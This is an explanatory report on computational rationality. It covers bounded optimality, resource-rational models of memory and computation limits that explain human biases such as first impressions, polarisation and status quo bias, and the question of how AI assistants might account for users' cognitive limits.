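# Computational rationality: explaining human choices by cognitive limits, and whether AI assistants should copy them

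## What computational rationality claims and why it matters for assistants

Computational rationality is the view, held by some cognitive scientists and AI researchers, that people make the best choices they can given their goals, their environment, and the limits of their own information processing. On this view, many choices that look foolish are sensible for someone who could not remember, see or work out any more at the time.

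Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, illustrate the idea with a mislaid phone. A man comes home, puts his phone on a bookshelf while he takes off his shoes, and an hour later has forgotten doing so. He searches his coat, then the car, then the sofa. His daughter, who saw him put the phone down, finds the search absurd. But he clearly remembers using the phone in the car and has no memory pointing to the bookshelf, so searching the car is a sensible choice given his faulty memory. The paper models this mathematically. A simulated person stores observations, which decay, forms a belief from what remains using the ordinary rules of probability, and then tends to take the action that looks best under that belief. Memory decay is one example of a cognitive bound, a limit on an agent's processing. Other examples are noisy perception and an inability to plan more than a few steps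 ahead.

It matters which explanation is right, because the man's daughter can say little about where he will look next if he is simply irrational. If his memory fades at some particular rate, she can make a fair guess, and she knows that a reminder would help.

### Expected utility, and why nobody maximises it

Calling a choice bad requires a standard, and the usual one is expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is from the chooser's point of view. The expected utility of an action *a* is the average utility of its possible outcomes *o*, with each outcome weighted by its probability if the person takes that action:

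$$EU(a) = \sum_o p(o \mid a)\, u(o)$$

The ideal agent of economic theory always takes the action with the highest expected utility (*EU*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives an example. One gamble gives an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20. Another has the same outcomes but a two-thirds chance of the loss. If each euro counts as one unit of utility, the first gamble has an *EU* of 5 and the second has an *EU* of 0, so the ideal agent takes the first.

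Utility need not be proportional to money. The textbook chapter *Rationality* (Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta, 2025) gives the example of a choice between £50 for certain and a 50% chance of £100. The average payment is the same, yet some people consistently take the certain £50. This need not be a mistake, because the second £50 may be worth less to them than the first.

Economists have a good reason to take this standard seriously. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few conditions will choose as if maximising expected utility. The person must be able to rank any two gambles, and the rankings must not run in circles. If one gamble ranks between two others, the person must consider some mixture of those two equally good. Mixing the same third gamble equally into both sides of a comparison must not change which side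 the person prefers. The theorem describes the pattern of a person's choices but gives no procedure for making them.

Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Computational rationality*, describe a driver on the way to an important presentation who sees a traffic jam ahead and has a few seconds to decide whether to take the last exit for miles. In principle the driver should compare every way the next hour could unfold on each route, but there is time to consider only a handful. The driver must also decide how far ahead to think, and whether to stop rehearsing the presentation to think about the route at all.

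More time would not make the ideal achievable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* reports the philosopher John Pollock's example of a person who makes 300 decisions in a week, with only two options for each. That person has 2³⁰⁰ possible plans for the week, about 10⁹⁰, which is more than the estimated number of elementary particles in the universe. The statistician Leonard Savage noticed a related problem in 1967. To comply fully with the theory, someone who must bet on a remote digit of π ought to calculate the digit first, even if the calculation costs more than the prize. Savage wondered whether adding the cost of thinking could repair the theory, but he suspected, though he could not prove it, that this would lead to paradox.

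### From Simon to bounded optimality

Herbert Simon had made this complaint to economists a decade earlier. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, which he drafted for the RAND Corporation in 1953, proposed a model of choice for organisms with limited powers of computation. The version published in 1955 became the founding paper of the field, and Simon coined the term "bounded rationality" for the programme in 1957. His best-known proposal is satisficing. A satisficer looking for a flat decides in advance what would be good enough and takes the first flat that passes, without listing every flat in the city or estimating the chance that each will still be free next week.

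Satisficing takes little thought and resembles what people do, but someone has to decide what counts as good enough. A car buyer whose standard is so low that the first car on the lot meets it saves thought but ends up with a bad car, and working out the right standard may be as hard as the original problem. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian thought Simon's work was useful for describing real agents, but they didn't find in it a general account of how a limited agent should be designed.

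Russell and Subramanian distinguish four notions of rationality in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), and chess illustrates the differences.

- **Perfect rationality.** The agent takes, at every instant, the action with the highest expected utility given what it has perceived so far. Choosing requires computation and computation takes time, so no such agent exists outside trivial environments.
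- **Calculative rationality.** The agent eventually returns the action that was right when it started thinking. A chess program with this property finds the right move, but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on the clock.
- **Metalevel rationality.** For each decision, the agent runs whichever sequence of computations gives the best result after subtracting the cost of deliberation. Choosing among computations also takes time, however, and is often harder than choosing the move.
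- **Bounded optimality.** The agent runs a program that does at least as well as any other program its machine could run.

Metalevel rationality is more feasible than that short entry suggests, if an approximation is acceptable. Gershman and colleagues describe an experimental system for emergency medicine that kept refining its estimate of a patient's condition while also estimating the value of refining it further. When that value fell to zero, the system stopped and recommended a treatment. But someone had to design the stopping rule, and metalevel rationality doesn't guarantee that the rule makes good use of the machine.

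Bounded optimality avoids the regress by moving the optimisation from actions to programs. In simplified notation, Russell and Subramanian define the optimal program as

$$q^{*} = \arg\max_{q \in Q_M} \sum_{E} \Pr(E)\, V(q, M, E)$$

*M* is the machine, *Q*<sub>M</sub> is the set of all programs that *M* can run, and *q* is one of them. *V* is the utility of what happens when *M* runs *q* in environment *E*, and Pr(*E*) is the probability of that environment, so the sum is the program's expected utility. "Arg max" means the program that makes this sum largest. Computation time needs no separate term, because a program that takes too long does worse in the environment, and *V* already includes that effect.

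A computer with eight megabytes of program memory can hold any of 2<sup>67,108,864</sup> programs. Few of them play legal chess, but at least one must have the best expected score under tournament conditions. So some program always meets the standard, which is not true of perfect rationality. But that program can be hard to find, and Russell and Subramanian admit that they cannot identify it for chess.

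They can do so for simpler machines. In one of their examples, a machine has three decision procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is known to be six seconds away, the best program runs only the five-second procedure. If the deadline is instead equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds, the seven-second procedure finishes in time on 30% of occasions, so running it alone is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The five-second procedure finishes in time on 50% of occasions, so running it alone is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. An observer who saw only the answer might well call it a mistake to use a procedure worth 0.5 when one worth 0.7 was available.

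### The idea in psychology

Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014), in *Computational Rationality*, applied bounded optimality to the study of people. They chose the new name because "bounded rationality" had come to suggest a rejection of optimality, which they wanted to keep. A theory of this kind begins with a machine (an account of what human memory, perception and muscles can do), an environment to which people have adapted, and a utility function. The theorist derives the best program for that machine and compares its behaviour with what people do. The theory does not assume that people do this optimising themselves by searching through all possible programs before acting. They may have acquired the program through evolution, upbringing or practice.

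Hornbæk and colleagues work through the example of searching a menu on a screen. The eye sees only part of the menu sharply at once, and each glance takes time. The modeller gives a simulated user a large reward for finding the target, a small penalty for every wrong item, and millions of practice attempts. If the menu is in random order, the simulated user learns to scan it systematically. If the designer has grouped related commands, it learns to check the first item of a group and jump to the next group when the target does not belong there. Both habits result from the limit on vision, the time each glance takes and the menu's layout, rather than from rules the modeller programmed in.

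With enough freedom to invent limits, a theorist could make any behaviour look optimal. Lewis and colleagues concede that their framework cannot be falsified and can only be more or less useful. Howes, Lewis and Singh (2014) likewise say that when a prediction fails, the theorist keeps the assumption of optimality and revises the account of the limits. This is acceptable as long as there is evidence for the limits besides the behaviour they are supposed to explain. Delays in the eye muscles, for instance, can be measured, and when Lewis and colleagues left such delays out of a model of reading, its predictions got worse. A memory limit added only to explain one unexpected result deserves much less trust.

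Other groups reached similar ideas under other names. Gershman and colleagues use "computational rationality" more broadly, for any system that seeks the highest expected utility while taking into account the computation this requires, and they present it as common ground for artificial intelligence, cognitive science and neuroscience. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) name the method of deriving a mental process as the best use of limited cognitive resources, then testing it on people. These approaches differ mostly in emphasis. In this report, "computational rationality" means the general view, "bounded optimality" the formal property, and "resource-rational analysis" the method.

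### Two rival accounts

The best-known alternative is Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's heuristics-and-biases programme, which holds that people judge by mental shortcuts, or heuristics, that produce systematic errors. Their most famous case describes Linda, a 31-year-old former philosophy student who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. About 85% of their subjects judged it more probable that Linda was a bank teller active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. That cannot be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Proponents of computational rationality can accept this, and both camps treat a bias as a systematic departure from what an agent without cognitive limits would do. They disagree about whether to stop at calling it an error or also ask whether a mind with these limits could have done better overall. Lieder and Griffiths also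 complain that psychologists have proposed so many heuristics that it is often hard to predict which one people will use in a new situation. Gershman and colleagues suggest that some of the so-called fallacies are what a mind making good use of limited resources would produce, though whether this is right depends on models of particular biases.

Gerd Gigerenzer views shortcuts much more favourably. In his account of ecological rationality, he argues that simple rules are rational when they fit the environment in which people use them, and that complete information and unlimited computation are the wrong ideal. Someone who has heard of only one of two tennis players can bet on the familiar name, and Gigerenzer found that this rule picked the winner in about 70% of Wimbledon matches. The rule needs no statistics, but an expert who recognises every player cannot use it. It also fails easily,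 for example when the famous player gets injured on court, and watching for such exceptions uses up some of the effort the rule saves. Gigerenzer and the proponents of computational rationality both build on Simon's work and agree that a shortcut can be rational. They disagree about optimisation, which Gigerenzer rejects and the others use to work out which shortcut a person should adopt and when to drop it. Lieder (2020) partly reconciles the two views with evidence that people choose among heuristics by weighing effort against benefits, and get better at this as they learn a new environment.

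### What an assistant should do with a user's limits

An assistant here is software that advises a person or acts on their behalf. It learns much of what it can about the person's goals by watching their behaviour, but behaviour reflects cognitive limits as well as goals. An assistant that ignored those limits might conclude from the phone search that the man wanted to visit his car. To do better, it needs a user model, an account of how a person's goals, beliefs and cognitive bounds together produce their actions. It can then attempt reward inference, which means working backwards from behaviour to goals.

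Knowing the limits does not settle what an assistant should do about them, since it need not share them. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) traces much of human thinking to limited time, limited computation, and the inability to copy one brain's contents into another. Machines can escape all three limits. A computer with a large enough lookup table can solve any Rubik's cube in at most 20 moves, while the fastest human solvers need around 50, using methods that fit in a short booklet. The human solution is longer because a person has to be able to learn it and carry it out.

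An assistant could respond to a user's limits in three ways.

**Imitation** means making the choice the user would have made, mistakes included. An imitating assistant sent to find the phone checks the coat and then the car, as the user would.

**Compensation** means using a model of the user's cognitive limits to help them reach their own goals, without copying those limits. The assistant works out what the man has probably forgotten and mentions the bookshelf. Zhu and colleagues have this kind of help in mind. Their assistant would judge whether a small hint is enough or the user's memory is poor enough to need direct advice.

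**Endorsed reasoning** is how a user would want to reason given enough time and information, rather than how they actually reason. An assistant that follows it needs to know the user's goals and how the user would want to weigh risks, settle conflicts between goals, and decide when to stop thinking.

In the phone example, compensation and endorsed reasoning lead the assistant to do the same thing, because the man wants his phone and would be glad to hear about the bookshelf. The choice between a certain £50 and an even chance of £100 is harder. If the user always takes the £50, an imitating assistant takes it too. A compensating assistant must first decide whether the habit expresses a dislike of risk, which is part of the user's goals, or a shortcut for avoiding arithmetic, which it may correct. An assistant guided by endorsed reasoning must find out what the user would think of the habit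 after considering a long run of such gambles, and the user may never have considered one.

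## Theory: how limits on memory and computation produce familiar biases

An assistant needs some idea of which habits a limited mind would have in order to tell whether a user's habit expresses their goals or saves effort. Theorists predict these habits by adding a limit to the standard model of choice and calculating the best behaviour that remains possible. Some penalise the agent for computation, some restrict its memory, and some penalise it for departing from its default behaviour. All three methods yield biases that psychologists had already documented in people.

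### Charging for computation

*I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) describes a person who must say whether a number is prime. The person wins $1,000 for a right answer and loses $1,000 for a wrong one, but can instead pass and collect $1. An ideal agent knows all mathematical facts, so it would always answer and take the $1,000. Most people without a computer would answer for 7 or 12 and pass on a ten-digit number.

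To make sense of passing, Halpern and Pass have the agent choose an algorithm instead of an answer. Each algorithm *M* has an output and a complexity, which can stand for its running time, the memory it uses, or how hard it is to think of. Both enter the agent's utility:

$$EU(M) = \sum_{s,t} \Pr(s,t)\; u\big(s,\; t,\; O(M,s,t),\; C(M,s,t)\big)$$

Here *t* is the input (the number), *s* is the state of the world, *O* is the algorithm's output and *C* is its complexity. In one version, the numbers run up to 2⁴⁰, a right answer is worth 10 and passing is worth 1. An algorithm that needs more than 2²⁰ steps (about a million) loses 10. An algorithm that answers the easy cases and passes on the rest can then score higher than one that is always right but slow.

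The agent has to choose its algorithm before it sees the number. Otherwise the best algorithm for 7,919 would correctly print "prime" at once, and the problem would no longer be hard. The model also has to include states of the world in which some arithmetic facts are false, so that someone who has not worked out whether 7,919 is prime can give some probability to each answer.

When computation is taken into account, information can be valuable because it saves work. Halpern and Pass imagine a secret number in a safe whose combination has 40 binary digits. The first 20 digits reveal nothing about the secret, so the usual calculation, which ignores computation, gives them no value. But they reduce the combinations left to try from about a trillion to about a million, so anyone who wanted the secret would pay for them.

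The same approach yields the first-impression bias, people's tendency to give early evidence more weight than later evidence. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) gives an example in which an agent has to guess a hidden digit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent can read a series of signals, each of which matches the digit with some probability above one half. It earns 1 point for a correct guess and loses a little for each signal it reads, because taking in a signal requires effort, as reading a newspaper article does.

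Suppose an agent earns 1 point for a correct choice and loses 0.03 points for each signal it reads. Each signal is independently right 70% of the time. The agent decides in advance how many signals to read, then goes with the majority. If it reads three, the majority is right when all three or exactly two are right, which has probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784. Subtracting 0.09 points for reading three signals leaves an expected score of 0.694.

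| Signals read | Chance of a correct guess | Cost of reading | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.03 | 0.670 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.09 | 0.694 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.15 | 0.687 |
| 7 | 0.874 | 0.21 | 0.664 |

Reading an even number of signals is never worth the extra effort. A second signal, for example, either agrees with the first or produces a tie, and neither makes the guess more accurate. So the agent reads three signals and ignores the rest, however many there are. If the first three are 0, 0 and 1, and the next ninety-seven are all 1, it guesses 0. If reading took no effort, the agent would count all hundred, and their order would make no difference.

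Any positive penalty per signal eventually has this effect, because accuracy cannot exceed 1 and each further signal adds less to it. The size of the bias depends on the penalty. At 0.01 per signal, the same agent would read eleven signals. The theory therefore predicts that first impressions matter less when evidence is easy to take in, a stronger claim than that people have a first-impression bias.

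An agent that can decide after each signal whether to stop does better still. With the original numbers, its best rule is to stop when one answer is two signals ahead, at which point it is about 84% sure. This rule nets 0.741 on average. It can also make two people's beliefs move further apart when they see the same evidence, an effect known as belief polarisation.

Suppose Ann starts out 70% sure that a defendant is innocent and Ben starts out 70% sure that he is guilty, as if each had already read one report supporting that view. Three reports then arrive, the first pointing to innocence and the other two to guilt. Ann reads the first, becomes 84% sure of innocence, and stops. For Ben, the first report cancels his initial leaning, and the next two make him 84% sure of guilt, so he stops after all three. Both have calculated correctly, but they disagree because Ann stopped before reading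 the evidence of guilt. More reports of guilt would not change her mind, because she is no longer reading them.

Halpern and Pass explain the status quo bias, people's tendency to stick with what they have, in much the same way. When Harvard offered its professors new health plans, those who already had a plan chose the new ones much less often than newly hired colleagues did. Analysing a plan takes effort, and someone who is fairly happy with their present one may sensibly decide not to start. The explanation is less convincing for the finding that the bias sometimes gets stronger when there are more alternatives. Halpern and Pass account for this by assuming that starting the analysis takes more effort when there are more options. That is plausible, but they give no evidence for it apart from the behaviour it explains.

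### Limiting memory

Other theorists restrict what the agent can remember but don't penalize it for thinking. They model it as a finite automaton, a simple computer with a fixed number of internal states. In the probabilistic version, the current state determines the probability of each action, and the current state and latest observation together determine the probability of moving to each other state. The automaton has no memory beyond its current state, so if two different histories lead to the same state, it cannot tell them apart from then on.

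A model can either penalize an agent's use of memory and computation or cap it, and the choice is partly one of convenience. Halpern and colleagues point out that a suitable penalty per state would lead an agent to choose an automaton of any given size. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) proposes a formalism in which forming memories is part of the decision problem.

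Wilson (2003), in *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, asked how an automaton with only *N* memory states should handle evidence. The automaton must eventually decide whether the world is in condition H or L, which start out equally likely. It receives a stream of signals, each right with probability ρ. Before each signal there is a small chance that the stream ends and the automaton has to decide at once. With unlimited memory, it could count the signals and, after a long stream, would almost certainly be right.

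Wilson worked out the best automaton for an agent that expects a long stream of signals. Its states form a line from most confident of L to most confident of H. It moves one step toward H after a signal for H and one step toward L after a signal for L. At either end, however, it ignores nearly all contrary signals, stepping back with only a small probability.

This stubbornness has a purpose. The agent has its best information in the end states, so it would like to be in one of them when the stream stops, which is a reason to stay. But if it never left, being in an end state would show only which way the early evidence had leaned. The best compromise is to leave rarely, yet often enough to make the trip many times before the decision. The agent's chance of deciding correctly then approaches

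$$\left[1+\left(\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\right)^{N-1}\right]^{-1}$$

With signals that are right 70% of the time and five memory states, this comes to 0.967. An agent that never left an end state would reach only 0.845.

The same rule polarises people. In Wilson's example, two people have four memory states each. One starts in state 2, leaning towards L, and the other in state 3, leaning towards H. Both see one signal for L and then two for H, the same pattern that divided Ann and Ben. The first person drops to state 1 and will probably stay there. The second drops to state 2 and then climbs to state 4. Both end up surer of their initial view. Something similar happened in a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment read the same studies.

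Wilson's agent never stops receiving signals, unlike an agent that must spend effort to read and eventually stops. Over a short stream, the first signals count most, but over a long enough one, Wilson's agent occasionally leaves the end states, so its starting point stops mattering and the most recent signals count most. An agent that has stopped reading doesn't show this reversal, so an experiment with long sequences of evidence could help distinguish the two explanations.

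The agent also misjudges how much it has learned. With five memory states and signals that are 70% accurate, a single signal moves its confidence from 50% to 84%, instead of the correct 70%. No amount of evidence can raise its confidence above 97%. The agent is therefore overconfident after a little evidence and underconfident after a lot, and Wilson cites experiments in which people show both tendencies. With many more memory states, the first-impression bias and polarisation become very unlikely, and the ceiling on confidence rises. The overconfidence after a little evidence remains, because each step still moves the agent's confidence as far as two signals should.

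A proof of this kind shows that a memory limit is enough to produce polarisation, but not that it is what polarises people, because there may be other ways to get the same result. *Bayesian Polarization* (2025) discusses an earlier theorem that ideal reasoners cannot polarise on shared evidence if they are uncertain about only one question with finitely many possible answers. They can polarise once they are also unsure about something else. For example, two people with perfect memories may move apart after reading the same study on capital punishment if they are also unsure how far to trust its authors.

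Stubbornness also helps only when the right answer stays the same, as it does for a juror during a trial but may not for an investor. Halpern and colleagues therefore studied a world that occasionally switches between good and bad times. A risky action earns 1 in good times and loses 1 in bad times, while a safe action earns nothing and gives no signals about which times the agent is in. An agent that clung to its opinion would keep taking the risky action long after times had turned bad, so the automata they propose do not have sticky end states. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of a switch in each round, an automaton with five states earned more than 0.4 per round on average, compared with 0.5 for an agent that always knew whether times were good or bad.

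Chatterjee and Hu (2021) similarly ask in which environments a finite automaton can still process evidence ideally. Where it can't, they identify two useful simplifications: ignoring some information and ignoring small differences between environments.

### A gambler with limited memory

In *Bounded Rationality in Las Vegas*, Liu and Halpern (2020) gave finite automata a harder task, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines, each with its own fixed but unknown probability of paying out. To learn which machine is best, the gambler has to use some pulls on worse ones. Liu and Halpern call a strategy optimal if its average loss per pull, compared with always playing the best machine, eventually shrinks to zero.

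They proved that no finite automaton is optimal in this sense. Some automata can reach a state from which they play the same machine forever. They reach it after a finite number of pulls, during which a poor machine can look good by luck, so for some arrangement of the machines they have a fixed chance of settling on the wrong one. Other automata never settle. From every state, they have some chance of playing an inferior machine within the next couple of pulls. Since there are finitely many states, the smallest of these chances is above zero, so the automaton keeps losing at some minimum rate forever. The theorem excludes a few special cases, such as a machine that always pays. Adding states can make the loss as small as one likes.

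Thompson sampling, a well-known optimal strategy, plays each machine with a probability equal to the chance that it is the best, given the results so far. But it needs an exact record of wins and losses, which grows without limit. Liu and Halpern wanted a rule a person might follow, so they based theirs on Simon's idea of settling for what is good enough.

1. The gambler starts with a very high aspiration, a payout rate that a machine must beat. There are 100 possible levels, and the highest is 99.5%.
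2. The gambler plays the first machine and keeps a score, starting from zero. If the aspiration is *v*, the score goes up by one with probability 1 − *v* after a win and down by one with probability *v* after a loss. Otherwise it stays where it is.
3. If the score reaches −3, the gambler moves on to the next machine. If it reaches +20, the gambler plays this machine from then on.
4. If every machine has failed, the gambler lowers the aspiration by one level and starts again with the first machine.

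The scoring compares the real machine with an imaginary one that pays at the aspiration rate *v*. If the real machine pays at rate *p*, the score changes on average by *p*(1 − *v*) − (1 − *p*)*v* = *p* − *v* per pull. It therefore tends to rise when *p* is above *v* and fall when *p* is below *v*.

With 50 machines, 100 aspiration levels and 23 possible scores, the automaton has 115,000 states, few enough to store in 17 bits. In simulations of 50,000 pulls, Liu and Halpern added a quick search in coarse steps to find roughly the right aspiration level. The machine the automaton ended up with had a payout probability that was on average 0.008 below the best machine's. The gap was 0.003 for Thompson sampling and 0.025 for another common strategy, which usually plays the machine with the best record and occasionally a random one. Unlike the automaton, both of these strategies need an unlimited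 record.

The gambler who follows this rule looks biased in several ways. Starting with the highest aspiration resembles optimism. Rejecting a machine at −3 but accepting it only at +20 resembles negativity bias, the tendency to give bad outcomes more weight than good ones. This asymmetry is sensible because the gambler will return to a rejected machine if the others do badly, whereas acceptance is final. A gambler who has accepted a machine sticks with it even if it starts losing, which resembles the status quo bias.

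These biases grow as states are removed, because one way to save states is to move the two thresholds closer to zero. A gambler who gives up at −1 may drop a good machine after a single loss. Reducing the upper threshold makes the gambler more likely to accept a poor machine after a lucky streak. Suppose a machine pays half the time and the aspiration is 59.5%. With thresholds of −3 and +20, the gambler has about a 0.03% chance of accepting it. If the upper threshold falls to +5, the automaton needs only 40,000 states, but the chance rises to about 10%.

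Wilson showed that a rule for weighing evidence was the best for its size, but Liu and Halpern did not show this for their aspiration rule. They also tested a knockout tournament, which compares machines in pairs and treats both sides alike. It used slightly fewer states and fell short by only 0.007. They favor the aspiration rule because a tournament makes the gambler change machines at every pull, which is awkward if the two machines are at opposite ends of a casino. The study shows that a gambler can have these biases and still play very well, but limited memory alone does not force anyone to have them.

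### Charging for information

A more general method leaves open what kind of thinking the agent does. It assumes that the agent has a default policy, *p*₀, which gives the probability of each action before any thought about the case at hand. Thinking changes these probabilities to *p*, and the agent pays for the change. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, describe an agent that maximises

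$$EU(p)-\frac{D(p)}{\beta}, \qquad D(p)=\sum_x p(x)\,\big[\log p(x)-\log p_0(x)\big]$$

*EU*(*p*) is the average of the utilities *U*(*x*) when the agent acts on *p*. *D*(*p*), known as relative entropy, measures in units of information how far the agent has moved from its default, and is zero if it hasn't moved. Each unit carries a penalty of 1/β, so an agent with a high β can think with little penalty. Ortega and Braun derive the logarithm from the assumptions that the penalty for reaching an outcome depends only on its probability, is higher for less probable outcomes, and adds up over successive steps.

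To find the best policy, differentiate with respect to each *p*(*x*), with a multiplier λ to make the probabilities sum to one:

$$U(x)-\frac{1}{\beta}\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}+1\right]-\lambda=0$$

Solving for *p*(*x*) gives

$$p(x)=\frac{p_0(x)\,e^{\beta U(x)}}{\sum_{x'}p_0(x')\,e^{\beta U(x')}}$$

The formula multiplies each action's default probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's utility. At β = 0 the agent follows its default, and as β increases without limit it always takes the best action. If the default gives every action the same probability, the formula becomes the Boltzmann model, which researchers also use to infer people's goals.

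This formula produces a bias toward habit. Suppose a commuter takes the old road 90% of the time by default, and today a new road is better by one unit of utility. With β = 1 she takes the new road 23% of the time, and with β = 3 she takes it 69% of the time. At β = 3, no other mixture of the two roads does better. After subtracting the penalty for using information, her mixture is worth 0.36, compared with 0.23 for always taking the new road and 0.10 for following her default.

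The commuter can behave this way without working through the formula. Grau-Moya and Braun (2015), in *Adaptive information-theoretic bounded rational decision-making with parametric priors*, describe an agent that draws a possible action from its default probabilities and is more likely to accept it the better it is. If the agent rejects the action, it draws again. At β = 3 the commuter would accept the new road every time it came to mind, but the old road only 5% of the times it did. Her choices would follow the formula exactly, and she would consider about seven suggestions per trip. At β = 5 she would choose the new road 94% of the time but need more than nine suggestions per trip.

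According to Grau-Moya and Braun, the default that works best on average is the agent's own average behaviour across the situations it meets. In their simulations, agents with few resources concentrated on a handful of actions that did fairly well in most situations. Agents with more resources kept a wider range of actions and chose among them case by case. A strong habit may therefore be right for a person with little time to think, even if it leads to the wrong choice in a particular situation.

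The weakness of this approach is that the amount of information a person gains doesn't always reflect the effort needed to get it. Someone who thinks a number is equally likely to be prime or composite needs one bit of information to find out which it is, whether the number has two digits or two hundred. The algorithmic model can account for the extra work the longer number requires, but the information-cost model can't unless the theorist changes β. Ortega and Braun leave the link between their costs and the time and memory that algorithms use to future work.

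### Can anyone find the best bounded program?

Most of these results describe the best behaviour under some limit, so they apply to people only if people come close to that behaviour. Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues object that limits make the best behaviour harder to find. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) quotes them as saying that optimisation "becomes more demanding mathematically with each constraint added."

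Complexity theory partly supports explanations of bias based on cognitive limits. A Markov decision process is a standard model in which an agent's actions move the world from one state to another. If the agent can see the current state, known methods find the best policy efficiently. *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (2011) proves that finding the best "blind" controller, which acts without seeing the state, is NP-hard. All known methods for NP-hard problems take enormously long on some large cases.

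But a limit can make a problem easier. When an agent sees only part of the world's state, a full solution must account for everything the agent has observed. *My Brain is Full* (2013) explains that finding the best plan for a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists believe is harder than NP-hard, and that no algorithm can solve the problem when the number of steps is unlimited. Restricting the agent to a small, fixed memory reduces the difficulty to NP-hard. This is still intractable in general, so Gigerenzer is right that adding limits does not make optimisation feasible, but limits do not always make it harder.

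Proponents of computational rationality reply that evolution or practice may already have done the searching. But Rich and colleagues prove that producing a resource-rational mind is an intractable problem for evolution too. Gigerenzer's own proposal of a mind stocked with simple rules faces the same difficulty. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* finds that an adaptation process would need astronomical resources to guarantee that such rules are even minimally rational.

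These proofs concern guarantees that hold even in the worst case. Evolution offers no such guarantees. It only had to produce minds that coped with the environments our ancestors met, some of which may have been far easier than the worst case. A good program can also be easy to find when the best one isn't. Halpern and colleagues could not work out the optimal automaton for a changing world, but they found a simple family of automata whose payoff gets arbitrarily close to the ideal, given enough states and a world that changes slowly enough. The objection still applies to anyone who simply assumes that a human habit is optimal. For each task, theorists have to show that people could have arrived at something close to the best program.

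### Deciding how long to think

The other objection is about the decision to stop. Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues (2021) write in *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* that an agent with limited resources must also decide how to use them, and that this decision itself uses resources. That decision could require another, and so on without end. The signal-reading example has this flaw because it subtracts 0.03 for every signal the agent reads but nothing for working out that three is the right number to read.

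Bounded optimality avoids the regress by judging whole programs, including the time they spend planning. In Ortega and Braun's answer, the agent must not reason about its limits at all. It searches at random until its resources run out and takes the best option it has found. They compare this to drawing numbered balls from an urn, returning each one and remembering the highest so far. More draws give a better result, but each adds less than the one before. In their example, the balls run from 1 to 10, each draw takes 0.02 off the result, and the best point to stop is after about 35 draws. The person drawing doesn't need to know this, but an outside observer can calculate it and check whether the person stops nearby.

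This removes the regress inside the agent, but something still has to set the stopping point. According to Rich and colleagues, defenders of resource rationality suggest that people have a further shortcut for choosing among shortcuts. If people learn it from experience, they don't need an endless chain of decisions. However, a rule learned in one environment may be wrong for the next. Someone who has learned that reading three signals is best when each reduces the payoff by 0.03 will probably keep reading three when the reduction falls to 0.01. Their net payoff is then 0.754, although they could get 0.812 by reading eleven.

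## Laboratory experiments: how well the models predict people

Even if a memory limit can be proved to produce a bias, people may have that bias for a different reason. To test this, researchers can set the payoffs of a task in a laboratory, calculate what an agent with the limit should do, and compare this with what people do. They can also change the payoffs and see whether people's choices change too. But the tasks are much simpler than most decisions an assistant would help with, and participants often get practice and immediate feedback that they would lack elsewhere.

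### Poachers and rangers

Liu and Halpern (2023), in *Strategic Play By Resource-Bounded Agents in Security Games*, studied a game between a poacher and a ranger. In each round, both pick one of several sites without knowing the other's choice. If they pick the same site, the ranger catches the poacher, who loses 1 point. Otherwise the poacher gains 1 point if there is a rhino at the site and nothing if there isn't. Whatever the poacher gains, the ranger loses. Both know the probability *d*<sub>i</sub> of finding a rhino at each site *i*. If the ranger goes there with probability *r*<sub>i</sub>, a visit is worth on average

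$$(1-r_i)\,d_i - r_i$$

to the poacher.

Suppose there are four sites, with rhino probabilities of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The game has one Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. The ranger spreads her visits so that every site is worth the same to the poacher, about 0.1 points per round. She goes to the richest site about 39% of the time and the poorest about 8%. The poacher must likewise make every site worth the same to the ranger, so he goes most often to the poorest one. People tend to do almost the opposite and visit each site in proportion to its chance of a rhino, which is known as probability matching.

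Liu and Halpern's poacher is a finite automaton that stores up to *M* of the ranger's visits. Once its memory is full, each new visit replaces a random old one. The automaton predicts that the ranger will keep visiting each site as often as in the stored visits, and goes to the site where the formula above gives the highest value. With room for 1,000 visits, it comes close to equilibrium play. As its memory shrinks, it moves towards probability matching, although it still makes the best choice given the visits it has stored.

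The reason is easiest to see when the poacher remembers only two of the ranger's visits. The ranger then seems to be at any remembered site at least half the time, so the poacher expects to lose by going there and chooses the richest site not in memory. If the ranger plays her equilibrium strategy, the richest site of all is absent from both remembered visits in 0.61 × 0.61 = 37% of rounds, and the poacher goes there in those rounds. The same reasoning for the other cases gives the last column below.

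| Chance of a rhino | Equilibrium poacher | Probability matching | Poacher with two memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 31% | 10% | 0% |
| 40% | 26% | 20% | 24% |
| 60% | 23% | 30% | 39% |
| 80% | 20% | 40% | 37% |

A longer memory makes the poacher's errors smaller, but they still bias him towards the rich sites. If he underestimates how often the ranger visits each site by five percentage points, the richest site looks 0.09 points better than it is, and the poorest only 0.06.

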